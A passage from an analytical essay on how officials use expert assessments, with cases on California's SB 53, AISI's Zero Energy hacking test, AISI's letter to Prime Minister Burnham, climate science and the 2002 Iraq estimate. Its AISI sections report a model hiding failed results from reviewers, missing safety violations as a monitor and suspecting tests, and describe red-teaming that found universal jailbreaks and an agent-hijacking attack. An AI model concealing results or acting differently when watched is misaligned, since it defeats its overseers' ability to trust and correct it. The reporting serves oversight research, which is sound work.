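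Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that the evidence of danger had grown since their March draft. By then OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out the need for them.

In its *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published the day after the report, the Transparency Coalition expected the report to shape state policy in the coming months. Newsom signed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after the veto.

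### What the law took from the report

Comparing the group's advice with the law that Newsom signed gives a mixed picture.

| What the group advised | What SB 53 does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Close |
| Make them disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft by insiders and outsiders | The framework must cover this | Close |
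| Require developers to report a narrow set of harmful incidents, and let users report too | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the public can also report them | Close |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report risks that break no law, and consider covering contractors | Protects reports of certain grave dangers, but only by employees who work on those risks | Partial |
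| Make it possible to update the thresholds | A state department recommends changes each year | Partial |
| Don't use computing power alone as a threshold, and avoid generic measures of company size | Uses computing power, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Weak |
| Encourage outside risk assessment and protect the researchers who do it | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside assessors, with no duty to use any and no new protection for researchers | Weak |
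| Make developers disclose where their training data comes from | Nothing, though a separate 2024 law covers part of this | None |

A close match does not show that the report was the cause. SB 1047 already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so Wiener had little need for the three experts to suggest them. CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster in SB 53, also came from the older bill.

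The dated drafts of SB 53 are more informative. Early in 2025, before the group published its draft, the bill contained little beyond whistleblower protections and CalCompute. In July, about three weeks after the group's final report, Wiener added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and said he had based them on the group's recommendations. The finished law names the group in its opening section and repeats several of its principles almost word for word. The report and the law also share the quite specific idea that the public, as well as developers, should be able to report incidents.

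But other things also changed in those weeks. On July 1 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI, which removed a good reason for California to wait. Several large developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring such frameworks would place little extra burden on them. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September.

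The governor's own objection to SB 1047 is the best evidence that the report gave political cover for a compromise. He vetoed that bill partly because it applied only to the largest models, yet SB 53 has the same limit, even though the group had criticised thresholds of this kind. The main difference is that SB 53 puts a lighter burden on companies. It doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, and its penalties are much weaker, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. Wiener's July version would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote, despite the group's support for outside checks.

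The report probably shaped the law's details more than it determined whether there would be a law. Wiener already wanted to regulate and used the report to work out a version that could survive, which is an elaborative use in Whiteman's terms. Newsom's use was at least partly strategic, since the report let him sign a bill from the same senator on the same subject without appearing to reverse himself. Without the report, California might well have passed a disclosure law anyway, but perhaps later and with different rules on incidents. The report's advice mostly failed where it went beyond what the companies and the governor would accept.

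### A report that supported waiting

A government can also use a finding to justify leaving policy unchanged, which makes it much harder to tell whether the finding mattered. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on open-weight models. Critics worried that nobody could recall such a model once people had downloaded it, and that users could remove its safeguards. Supporters pointed to the benefits for research and competition.

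The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the department, published the report in July 2024. The agency concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restricting open-weight models at that time, or to rule out restricting them later. Its standard was marginal risk, meaning the risk these models add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing technology. Bommasani and colleagues later recommended the same standard to California.

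The agency also advised the government to keep collecting evidence and comparing it with indicators of growing risk, and to act if the indicators showed that the danger had become too great.

The advice not to restrict open models was easy to follow, because restricting them would have been a drastic step that many companies and researchers opposed. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that controlled the weights of some very advanced closed models and exempted open ones. This was consistent with the report, but the department might well have exempted them without it.

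The monitoring advice is a better test because following it required action. There is no clear public evidence that the government built the system the agency described. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, six months after the report came out, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged open models. The American testing centre's evaluation of DeepSeek's models later that year overlaps with what the agency wanted, but it was a single evaluation, and the agency wanted regular checks on whether open models had become too dangerous to leave unrestricted.

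The two halves of the report depended on each other. Waiting for better evidence is sensible only if someone is collecting it and someone else will look at it; otherwise the government is just not acting. The British institute's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones is the kind of indicator that would have been useful here, but it comes from another country's testers, and no American official has to respond to it.

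### Zero Energy and the advice to patch within hours

The clearest recent case of a state institute's test affecting official guidance came on December 1, 2026, when AISI published results from Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building this simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation, of a small and weakly defended network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network had stronger security and no planted way in.

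OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in AISI's hardest cyber test in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which is still very high for a network that AISI had expected to last much longer.

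The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, published its response the same day. Its headline was *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the main advice:

- Remove internet access from anything that does not need it.
- Install security fixes on the remaining internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)".
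- Replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor.
- Review any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier, because it is probably out of date.

The invented health ministry's three-day limit would already be too slow for this.

The NCSC had to decide what to tell organisations and how urgently, and it had the authority to do so. It had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so its staff knew what the results could and could not show. The link between the test and the advice is explicit, and at least one of the agency's forecasts seems to be based on AISI's measurements. AISI's work suggests that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach similar hacking ability during 2027.

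Even so, the test changed the urgency of the advice more than its content. The NCSC acknowledged that its recommendations were not new, and security experts had been telling companies to patch faster and disconnect old machines for years. The NCSC might have issued a similar warning soon even without the test, given how quickly the models were improving. The advice is not binding, and it is too early to know how many organisations will follow it.

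Both bodies acknowledged the limits of the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than intended. AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection in a live network. The NCSC warned readers not to treat them as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet basic security standards. Acting on an imperfect test is reasonable here because disconnecting an unneeded system costs little and also helps against human attackers.

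AISI's test apparently did not change the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI examined a version of the model between November 10 and 13, and OpenAI launched the model soon afterwards. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", and AISI said its results supported the rating. If OpenAI had already decided to release a model with that rating, with safeguards in place, AISI's confirmation was unlikely to change that decision. A finding that the safeguards were easy to defeat might have changed it.

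AISI's earlier results had reached officials in a similar way. In April 2026 the British government wrote to business leaders about the growing danger of AI-assisted attacks. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) cites AISI's analysis of Mythos to explain the warning, although Anthropic's announcement had come first. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study of the pilots that used AI to find flaws in official systems, also cites AISI's evaluations as part of the reason for the pilots.

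Zero Energy could still affect a law. Ministers are considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Zero Energy's results are relevant to how quickly those services should have to fix their systems. They are much less relevant to reporting near misses involving AI agents, because the models were doing what the testers had told them to. An amendment on patching times that used AISI's figures would be good evidence of instrumental use.

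### Tests that changed safeguards

Government tests have had their most direct effects inside companies. In 2025 OpenAI gave the American testing centre, then called CAISI, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre found two new security flaws. Its staff at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. But when the staff combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

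From May 2025, AISI tested whether people could get around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. The two teams met roughly once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Each time AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and AISI tried again.

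The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product or how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining the systems that detect dangerous requests. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards to be substantially stronger. Developing a successful universal attack then took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker.

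These findings changed decisions when so many reports do not because the engineers who received them could change the product themselves, without a vote or a consultation. A working attack also showed them fairly precisely what to fix. A day's repair is little work compared with the harm of a stolen account, so even a modest chance that attackers would find the same flaw justified it. OpenAI would have had far more reason to argue if the testers had concluded that it should postpone GPT-5 for six months.

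Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which benefits from looking responsive. AISI confirmed the work in general terms in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, where it also described a similar collaboration with Anthropic. Companies are more likely to publicise the flaws they fixed than the ones they decided not to fix, so outsiders can't tell what share of the testers' findings led to a change.

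The benefit to the public is also uncertain. OpenAI points out that AISI had information and tools that real attackers lack, and that during the tests the company had switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts. These conditions helped AISI find weaknesses quickly, but without them criminals might never have found some of those weaknesses.

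## When an assessment changes how officials see the problem

An assessment that doesn't settle a decision can still change what officials take for granted, and so affect decisions years later. This conceptual use is the hardest kind to prove. In the invented hospital case, the finance ministry built its bank exercise on a report that some of its staff had forgotten. In climate policy, the best-documented long-running case, most governments accepted the scientists' main findings long before they did much in response.

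### How ideas spread through government

Carol Weiss called this the "enlightenment function" of research in a 1977 paper. Conaway thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use.

Weiss developed the idea in a 1980 paper, *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion*, using the same interviews with 155 mental health officials as her work on truth and utility tests. Many officials said that research affected their work, but few could name a study that had changed a particular decision. Some did not think of themselves as making decisions. They wrote memos, answered letters and drafted plans, and each small step ruled out a few options until only one was left. Weiss called this "decision accretion". Nobody can tell which study influenced a decision if they don't know when it was made.

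"Knowledge creep" was her name for the way research enters this process. Daviter quotes her description of a "slow trickle" that gradually changes how officials define an issue and which options they consider. In the hospital case, it might go like this:

1. An economist at the finance ministry reads the health ministry's report and writes in a briefing that cyberattacks are getting cheaper.
2. A newspaper runs a story about the nine-hour attack, without naming the researchers.
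3. Some months later, a consultant tells the ministry much the same thing, and it sounds familiar.
4. The economist leaves. A successor finds the old briefing and copies the sentence into a planning document as background.
5. The team designing the bank exercise starts from that document and assumes many attackers.

The researchers' names disappear at the second step, and by the fifth the team treats the finding as an assumption. Nobody on the team knows the source, so they aren't deliberately hiding it.

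Repetition does much of the work here, and it can mislead. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that cheap AI attacks threaten the banks. The official then reads five reports, each of which is twice as likely to appear if the threat is real as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by two for each independent report:

new odds = old odds × 2⁵ = (1 ÷ 9) × 32 = 32 ÷ 9, or a 78% chance

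But if all five reports repeat the same study, the official has seen only one piece of evidence, and the odds should rise to 2 ÷ 9, or an 18% chance. An official who has forgotten where the claims came from can't tell which calculation applies.

### Objections to the enlightenment account

The account is very hard to disprove, which is its most obvious problem. If policy changes soon after a report, the authors can take credit, and if nothing happens, they can say that ideas need ten years to spread. People whose reports have been ignored also have a reason to believe it, because it is comforting. Officials have little reason to correct the authors, since telling a researcher that a report "informed our thinking" is polite and doesn't commit the ministry to anything.

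Evaluators can make the claim testable by writing down beforehand which assumption a report should change. In the hospital case, they could count how many planning documents assume that only a few skilled groups can attack a bank, then check again two years later. They would need to compare ministries that received the report with those that did not. If the assumption disappeared equally fast in both groups, the officials probably got the idea from the news.

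According to Daviter, Weiss wrote in 1986 that knowledge creep was largely a descriptive metaphor, and that researchers knew little about how or when it worked. Her worry about "endarkenment", the spread of wrong ideas, also applies to AI risk assessments. The results of a vivid but badly designed test may spread faster than those of a careful one because they are easier to repeat.

The political scientist Paul Sabatier tried to build a fuller theory on Weiss's idea and reached a narrower conclusion. He thought evidence mostly changes secondary choices, such as which policy instrument to use, and largely leaves officials' basic view of a problem intact. He expected research to have most influence when governments leave a matter to experts insulated from politics, and when science can answer the question fairly directly. Critics complained that he had dropped the most interesting part of Weiss's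 account.

Daviter's own objection is about power, because how officials define a problem affects which of them gets to deal with it. If advanced AI is mainly a matter of science and growth, the science department should lead, but if it is mainly a threat to national security, the security agencies have a better claim. Weiss expected research to have more influence on how officials see a problem where it disturbed few institutional interests. Daviter argues that research can also have this influence where those interests conflict, because agencies fighting over a subject will look for evidence that it belongs to them. Policy can then change suddenly rather than gradually, which he calls a "knowledge shift".

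This correction is useful for AI, where responsibilities are still changing. It also makes conceptual use harder to distinguish from symbolic use, since an agency may sincerely change how it sees a problem and gain a bigger budget as a result.

### Climate science since 1979

In 1979 Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, asked the US National Academy of Sciences whether the government could trust forecasts of global warming. A panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for a week at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. It compared the results of the main computer models and looked for any physical effect the modellers had missed that might cancel the warming, but found none. The panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a probable range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C.

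Officials could use this number to connect emissions to temperature. Ignoring other greenhouse gases, the relationship is roughly:

eventual warming = *S* × log₂(carbon dioxide concentration ÷ 280)

Here *S* is the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and 280 parts per million is the concentration before industrialisation. If *S* is 3°C, a government that wants to keep warming to 2°C has to stop the concentration from settling above about 444 parts per million. The limit is about 706 if *S* is 1.5°C and about 381 if it is 4.5°C. The concentration was about 337 when the panel met and about 425 in 2024. So within the panel's range, warming could have been a problem for later generations or one that required almost immediate action.

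The Charney report had a senior sponsor and a clear answer, but it did not lead to limits on emissions. Carter lost the 1980 election. In 1983 another academy panel, chaired by the physicist William Nierenberg, largely accepted the report's estimate of warming but advised the government to do more research before restricting fossil fuels.

Climate change gained political attention in the hot summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. That year two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write its reports, which assess published research and do not prescribe policies. Government representatives then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This process is slow and lets governments weaken the wording, but it requires someone in each participating government to read the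 summary closely. Ministers also can't easily dismiss a sentence that their own officials have approved.

| Year | What the assessment concluded | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C (Charney) | Paid for more research |
| 1990 | Emissions will cause warming, but the warming so far could be natural (IPCC) | Agreed a climate convention in 1992, with no binding limits |
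| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a human influence | Agreed binding targets for rich countries at Kyoto in 1997 |
| 2001 | Humans have likely caused most recent warming (at least a 66% chance) | Brought Kyoto into force in 2005, without the United States |
| 2007 | Very likely (at least 90%) | Made voluntary pledges at Copenhagen in 2009 |
| 2013 | Extremely likely (at least 95%) | Agreed in Paris in 2015 that every country would submit a plan |
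| 2021 | Human influence is unequivocal | Agreed to "phase down" some coal power |

The order of events doesn't prove that each report caused the next agreement. The evidence is strongest for the 1990 report, because the United Nations opened negotiations on the convention within months of its publication.

By 2015 nearly every government accepted that people were warming the planet, and many officials were acting on the idea without thinking about its source. For example, an engineer designing a flood wall in England adds an allowance for climate change from official guidance, and can do so without having read the IPCC's reports or heard of Charney.

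Policy lagged far behind the Charney report, with the first climate treaty coming 13 years later and binding targets coming into force after 26 years. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels almost doubled between 1979 and 2024. They might have risen further without the assessments, but no one can measure by how much.

Changes in the main estimate can't explain the delay, because the IPCC's best estimate of *S* was still 3°C in 2021, although the likely range had narrowed to 2.5–4°C. Scientists became much surer that warming had started and that people were responsible, so some early caution was reasonable. But replacing fossil fuels was also expensive, much of the benefit would go to people in other countries or not yet born, and powerful industries opposed it. An assessment can inform officials about a problem without removing these other reasons for doing nothing.

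### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have a smaller part in the International AI Safety Report than in the IPCC's work, to which it is often compared. Britain commissioned the report as host of the 2023 Bletchley summit, with the support of the other countries there. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the January 2025 edition, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. These advisers could comment on drafts, but Yoshua Bengio and the other writers decided what went into the report.

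Backing the report therefore means less than approving an IPCC summary. The writers can work faster and governments can't weaken their findings, but fewer officials have a reason to read every sentence. The second edition appeared in February 2026, before an AI summit in New Delhi, with the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The United States declined to back it, as Bengio confirmed at the time. Its refusal probably made little difference to the contents, but it gave American officials one less reason to pay attention to the report.

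Neither edition recommends policies. China, the United States and the European Union regulate AI very differently, so recommendations would have either lost the report some of its backers or been too vague to say much. Leaving them out also lets a minister accept the evidence without accepting anyone's programme. But as with the Office of Technology Assessment's studies, officials have no recommendation to cite when defending an unpopular decision.

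Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, sent the report to the chair of the Commons science committee on January 29, 2025. In the covering letter, Kyle (2025) presented the government's work on AI safety alongside a plan to use AI for economic growth. He cited the report again the next month, when he explained why his renamed institute would still study loss of control. These citations show that Kyle found the report useful, but not that it changed his mind.

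The report's ideas have also spread through the people who wrote it. Bengio led one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the 2025 edition, was a lead author of California's expert report that year. The international report sorted AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the California group used much the same categories. An evaluator could credit this overlap to the report or to Bommasani, who would have brought his views to California anyway.

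The 2025 edition also described an "evidence dilemma". AI can advance so suddenly that governments may have to choose between acting on weak evidence, when action could prove unnecessary, and waiting for strong evidence, which could come too late. An idea like this stays relevant longer than a test score. The writers found that a yearly report was too slow to keep up with the scores, and published two shorter updates in late 2025.

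In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a second body of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write yearly reports that describe evidence without prescribing policy. The panel could reach governments that have no part in Bengio's report. But if both bodies review the same few studies, officials should not treat their agreement as two independent findings.

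### AISI's letter to the prime minister

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) gives a much closer view of one warning to one politician. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, addressed the four-page letter directly to Burnham on November 29, 2026.

Its main subject is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the evidence. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

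The institute also gave figures on hacking. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. The difference matters a great deal to anyone planning a year ahead:

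growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Tasks become 2.8 times as long in a year if the doubling time is eight months, and 5.3 times as long if it is five. A department still planning around the older eight-month figure would expect about half the growth it was going to get.

De Zoete and Burnikell's other main claim was that methods for keeping AI safe are not improving fast enough. They wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra supports their concern. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when given the chain of thought (the model's written reasoning). These misses are a bad sign for any plan to have AI systems check each other's work. In 85% of runs the model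 suspected it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

The two directors believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they remained "highly uncertain". Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their further warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is close to the evidence dilemma described in Bengio's January 2025 report. AISI has provided the report's secretariat, so the idea may have come from the report, or the same people may have held it all along.

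### What Burnham did with it

On Monday, November 30, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons select committees. According to The Straits Times, he read out the letter's conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain". The Prime Minister's Office left those words out of its statement that afternoon. It wrote, with some caution, that the world "could be approaching" a tipping point, but quoted Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching" one.

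The letter then spread quickly. By Tuesday evening the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten had published an article on it, Fischer-Nielsen's *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (2026), with a headline about the letter sending a chill down people's spines. Officials in Copenhagen who never read the four-page letter may well remember the headline.

Burnham proposed an agreement among the G20 countries, which he called the Manchester Compact. It would have four parts:

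- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of criminals and other "bad actors".

He hopes that leaders will agree to it at their summit in November 2027, but accepts that governments might have to act sooner. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami on December 14 and 15, 2026. Agreement will be difficult. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

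### Did he ask for the letter?

Burnham's office says that AISI's letter "briefed him" on the risks and that he asked the institute to publish it. The public record does not show whether he also asked AISI to write it.

The timing is somewhat suspicious. The letter is dated the day before a scheduled hearing, and Burnham's office says he had been talking to AISI in the preceding days. His staff very likely knew the letter was coming, and may have requested it so that he could quote it. But AISI could equally have chosen the date because it knew he would be facing questions from MPs.

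If Burnham ordered the letter to support an announcement, he was its sponsor and it was at least partly symbolic from the start. If the directors wrote it on their own initiative, testers used their access to raise a danger that nobody had asked about that week. Emails between AISI and the prime minister's staff would probably show which happened.

### What the record supports so far

Burnham's view of AI seems to have changed in 2026, but much of the change came before the letter. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that he admitted he had at first needed persuading to put an AI minister in his Cabinet. In September he told reporters that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham was already planning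 a worldwide agreement through the G20. He told the United Nations the same thing that week, according to kl.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* (2026), a Lithuanian news report.

This looks like conceptual use of expert warnings in general. AISI may have contributed through months of private advice, but so did others. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on November 28, the day before the letter's date. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with the help of AI, had also just forced services offline.

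Comparing his announcements with what came before them leaves fairly little that only the letter could explain.

| Announcement on November 30 | What came before it | What the letter may have added |
|---|---|---|
| A G20 agreement on AI | The plan he described in September | Urgency, and more emphasis on self-improving AI |
| A Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair | The AI Taskforce, since July | Possibly a reason to create it now |
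| A review of every department's cyber defences | The attack on the pensions department | Probably little |
| International principles before any AI bill | A government reply on November 20 that stressed existing regulators | No visible change |

The last row is evidence against a large effect on domestic policy. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that there is still no timetable for an AI bill. If the prime minister had just learned something that overturned his view of the danger, he might have changed that position, although a new law takes time and he may sincerely think one country can't solve the problem alone.

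The Cabinet committee is more interesting because, on Daviter's account, a new understanding of a problem has its largest effects when it also changes who is in charge. Through it, Burnham has given himself formal responsibility for AI, and departments that had treated AI mainly as a source of growth will have to argue their case to him. If the committee's papers cite the letter as the reason it was created, that would be a small but real instrumental use of the letter.

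So far the record supports symbolic use quite well, and some conceptual use of AISI's work over a longer period. It does not yet show that the letter changed a specific decision.

AISI is due to publish standards before the Miami meeting. If the British government adopts them as its negotiating position, they will offer an early chance to look for such a change. By the usual tests for tracing a decision, a general promise of human control would be weak evidence, since Burnham could have made it in September. A rule that developers must tell governments what share of their research AI is doing would be much better evidence, especially if drafts from before November 29 did not contain it. So would a decision to hold back some kinds of automated research until developers could show that their safety methods worked.

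Conceptual use would instead show up in how officials plan. Officials who had absorbed the letter's warning about late evidence would stop writing plans that take effect only after an acceleration has been confirmed. They might set a date for a precaution or act at the first ambiguous sign. An evaluator could look for that change in departments' emergency plans over the next few years, including plans written by people who have never heard of the letter.

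## When an assessment is used to justify, delay or claim authority

Andy Burnham's use of AISI's letter was probably at least partly symbolic. People can use an assessment symbolically to justify a position, claim authority or delay a decision. Outsiders can look for signs of each, though most of these signs also have innocent explanations.

### Why officials pay for research they don't use

In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, the political scientist Christina Boswell asks why officials keep ordering research when critics regularly accuse them of ignoring it, including research their own departments ordered. In the early 2000s the British civil service was spending about £1.4 billion a year on policy-related research. The usual explanations for why research is ignored are that the findings are unpopular with voters, that officials have no time to read them, or that researchers write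 about the wrong things. Boswell accepts that each is partly true, but points out that none explains why officials keep paying for more.

Her answer is that research can be valuable to an organisation even if it doesn't change policy. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, describes two symbolic functions:

- **Legitimising:** an organisation that people see using research looks competent, which strengthens its claim to money or to responsibility for a subject.
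- **Substantiating:** research lends authority to a particular policy that the organisation wants and others oppose.

She expects both to be more common when an organisation feels insecure about its future or share of resources, but the other conditions differ. Organisations mostly seek legitimacy from research when others judge them by what they say and decide rather than by results. People can judge a fire service by how quickly it puts out fires, so it has a good reason to look for research that would make it faster. A ministry responsible for AI risk can't be judged this way, because nobody can count the disasters it prevented.

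Research helps justify a policy only if people disagree about the policy and accept that evidence can settle the argument. If they disagree about values, a study will persuade few of them. AI policy only partly meets these conditions, because both sides may accept a measurement of how well a model can hack and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

Boswell's theory doesn't cover delay, which the National Research Council mentions as one purpose of symbolic use. Ordering a study is a convenient way to delay because it looks like action. Ministers are most tempted to do this when they would suffer politically whether they acted or openly refused to, and when the study will finish after the pressure has passed.

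### The European Migration Network

Boswell's main example is a research network that the European Commission's justice directorate set up in 2002. The directorate said the network would supply data and studies to improve European policy on immigration and asylum. But the directorate also had to keep justifying its role, because many national governments resisted common policies on this sensitive subject. Boswell carried out nine interviews, collected questionnaires from ten of the directorate's officials and sat in on three of the network's meetings.

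The directorate seemed unsure at first what it wanted to know. One official told her that the network's task was "deliberately very broad". The first major study was about how immigration had affected Europe's societies, which turned out to be far too large a question. The directorate cancelled the launch planned for summer 2005 and published the study in March 2006, after heavy editing.

Later studies had narrower subjects, but some came too late. A study of how countries receive asylum seekers appeared in May 2006, when the European law on the subject was already in force. Another, on migrants who return home voluntarily, was due several months after national governments discussed the issue.

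Few directorate staff outside the network's team knew about its studies. One official said "no-one's really mentioned it". Meanwhile, the directorate was printing glossy brochures and sending the first reports to members of the European Parliament with letters from its director-general. So it put far more effort into publicising the network than into using its findings, as Boswell would expect of an organisation seeking legitimacy.

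Senior officials also hoped the network would support the policies they preferred. Some subjects, such as migrants working in health care, were too sensitive for governments to negotiate over. Asking national officials to study such a subject together might get them used to the idea of cooperating on it, which would help the policy whatever the study found.

The case shows that symbolic use happens, but not how common it is. Boswell deliberately chose an organisation and a subject that made symbolic use likely, and she expected it more at the Commission than at the other two organisations in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*. She also thinks the studies were late partly because of poor coordination. From about 2004 the directorate tried to time studies to fit its plans for new laws.

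### Signs of symbolic use

Boswell's indicators, together with the earlier advice on tracing a decision, suggest four things to check.

| Sign | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders took a public position before the report | Justification | They had already heard the findings in private |
| They quote the findings that help them and leave out the doubts | Justification | A speech has no room for every caveat |
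| They publicise the commission, but few colleagues know the contents | Claiming authority | The few who needed the findings got them in a briefing |
| The report is due after the date set for the decision | Delay, if the decision then has to wait; show, if it goes ahead anyway | Poor planning, or a study meant for a later decision |

Boswell expects officials who use research instrumentally to care little about publicity. With AI assessments, publicity is a weaker sign of non-instrumental use, because some findings are useful only if many people hear them. The National Cyber Security Centre had to publicise AISI's hacking test to persuade companies to patch their systems faster.

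The second sign, an omitted caveat, matters most when the caveat would change what a listener thinks the government should do. An evaluator can put the caveat back into the quotation and see whether the argument still holds.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

The history of the US intelligence estimate on Iraq shows all but the last of these signs. A National Intelligence Estimate gives the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies on a subject. By September 2002 President George W. Bush's administration was publicly arguing for action against Iraq, but the agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

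Senators asked the director of central intelligence for an intelligence estimate. Richard Durbin wrote to him on September 9. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, wrote the next day, and Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin wrote within another week. The agencies finished the estimate in three weeks, although the official in charge said that estimates normally take months.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* records that several analysts later complained about the rush. One at the Energy Department said that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur". The haste also affected the wording. The summary stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and a CIA analyst thought the statement should have begun with "we assess that". But many of the analysts said more time would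 not have changed their main conclusions, and the committee agreed that it would not have corrected the fundamental errors.

Senators received the 92-page estimate three days before they expected to vote on authorising war. Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, cites a Washington Post report that at most six senators and a few members of the House read past the five-page summary. In a later survey by The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, 22 of the senators who had been serving at the time said they had read it all, which is still less than a quarter of the Senate. Jackson suspects that this number is too high, because admitting otherwise would have been embarrassing. Graham read the estimate, found it full of dissents and conditions, and voted against the war.

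The public saw a different document, a white paper that the CIA issued on October 4 and officials presented as a version of the estimate without the secrets. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008) compares it with a July draft of the paper, written about two months before any senator asked for the estimate. The draft had the same illustrations and much of the same argument. According to Prados, every later change strengthened the case against Iraq.

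Officials also quoted selectively. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, Rockefeller (2008) presented the Senate committee's findings that officials had left caveats and dissenting views out of their speeches, and had declassified intelligence that helped their case while keeping other material secret. Rockefeller, a Democrat who then chaired the committee, acknowledged that many of the speeches did match the intelligence, which was itself wrong.

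### Did the estimate mislead policy or follow it?

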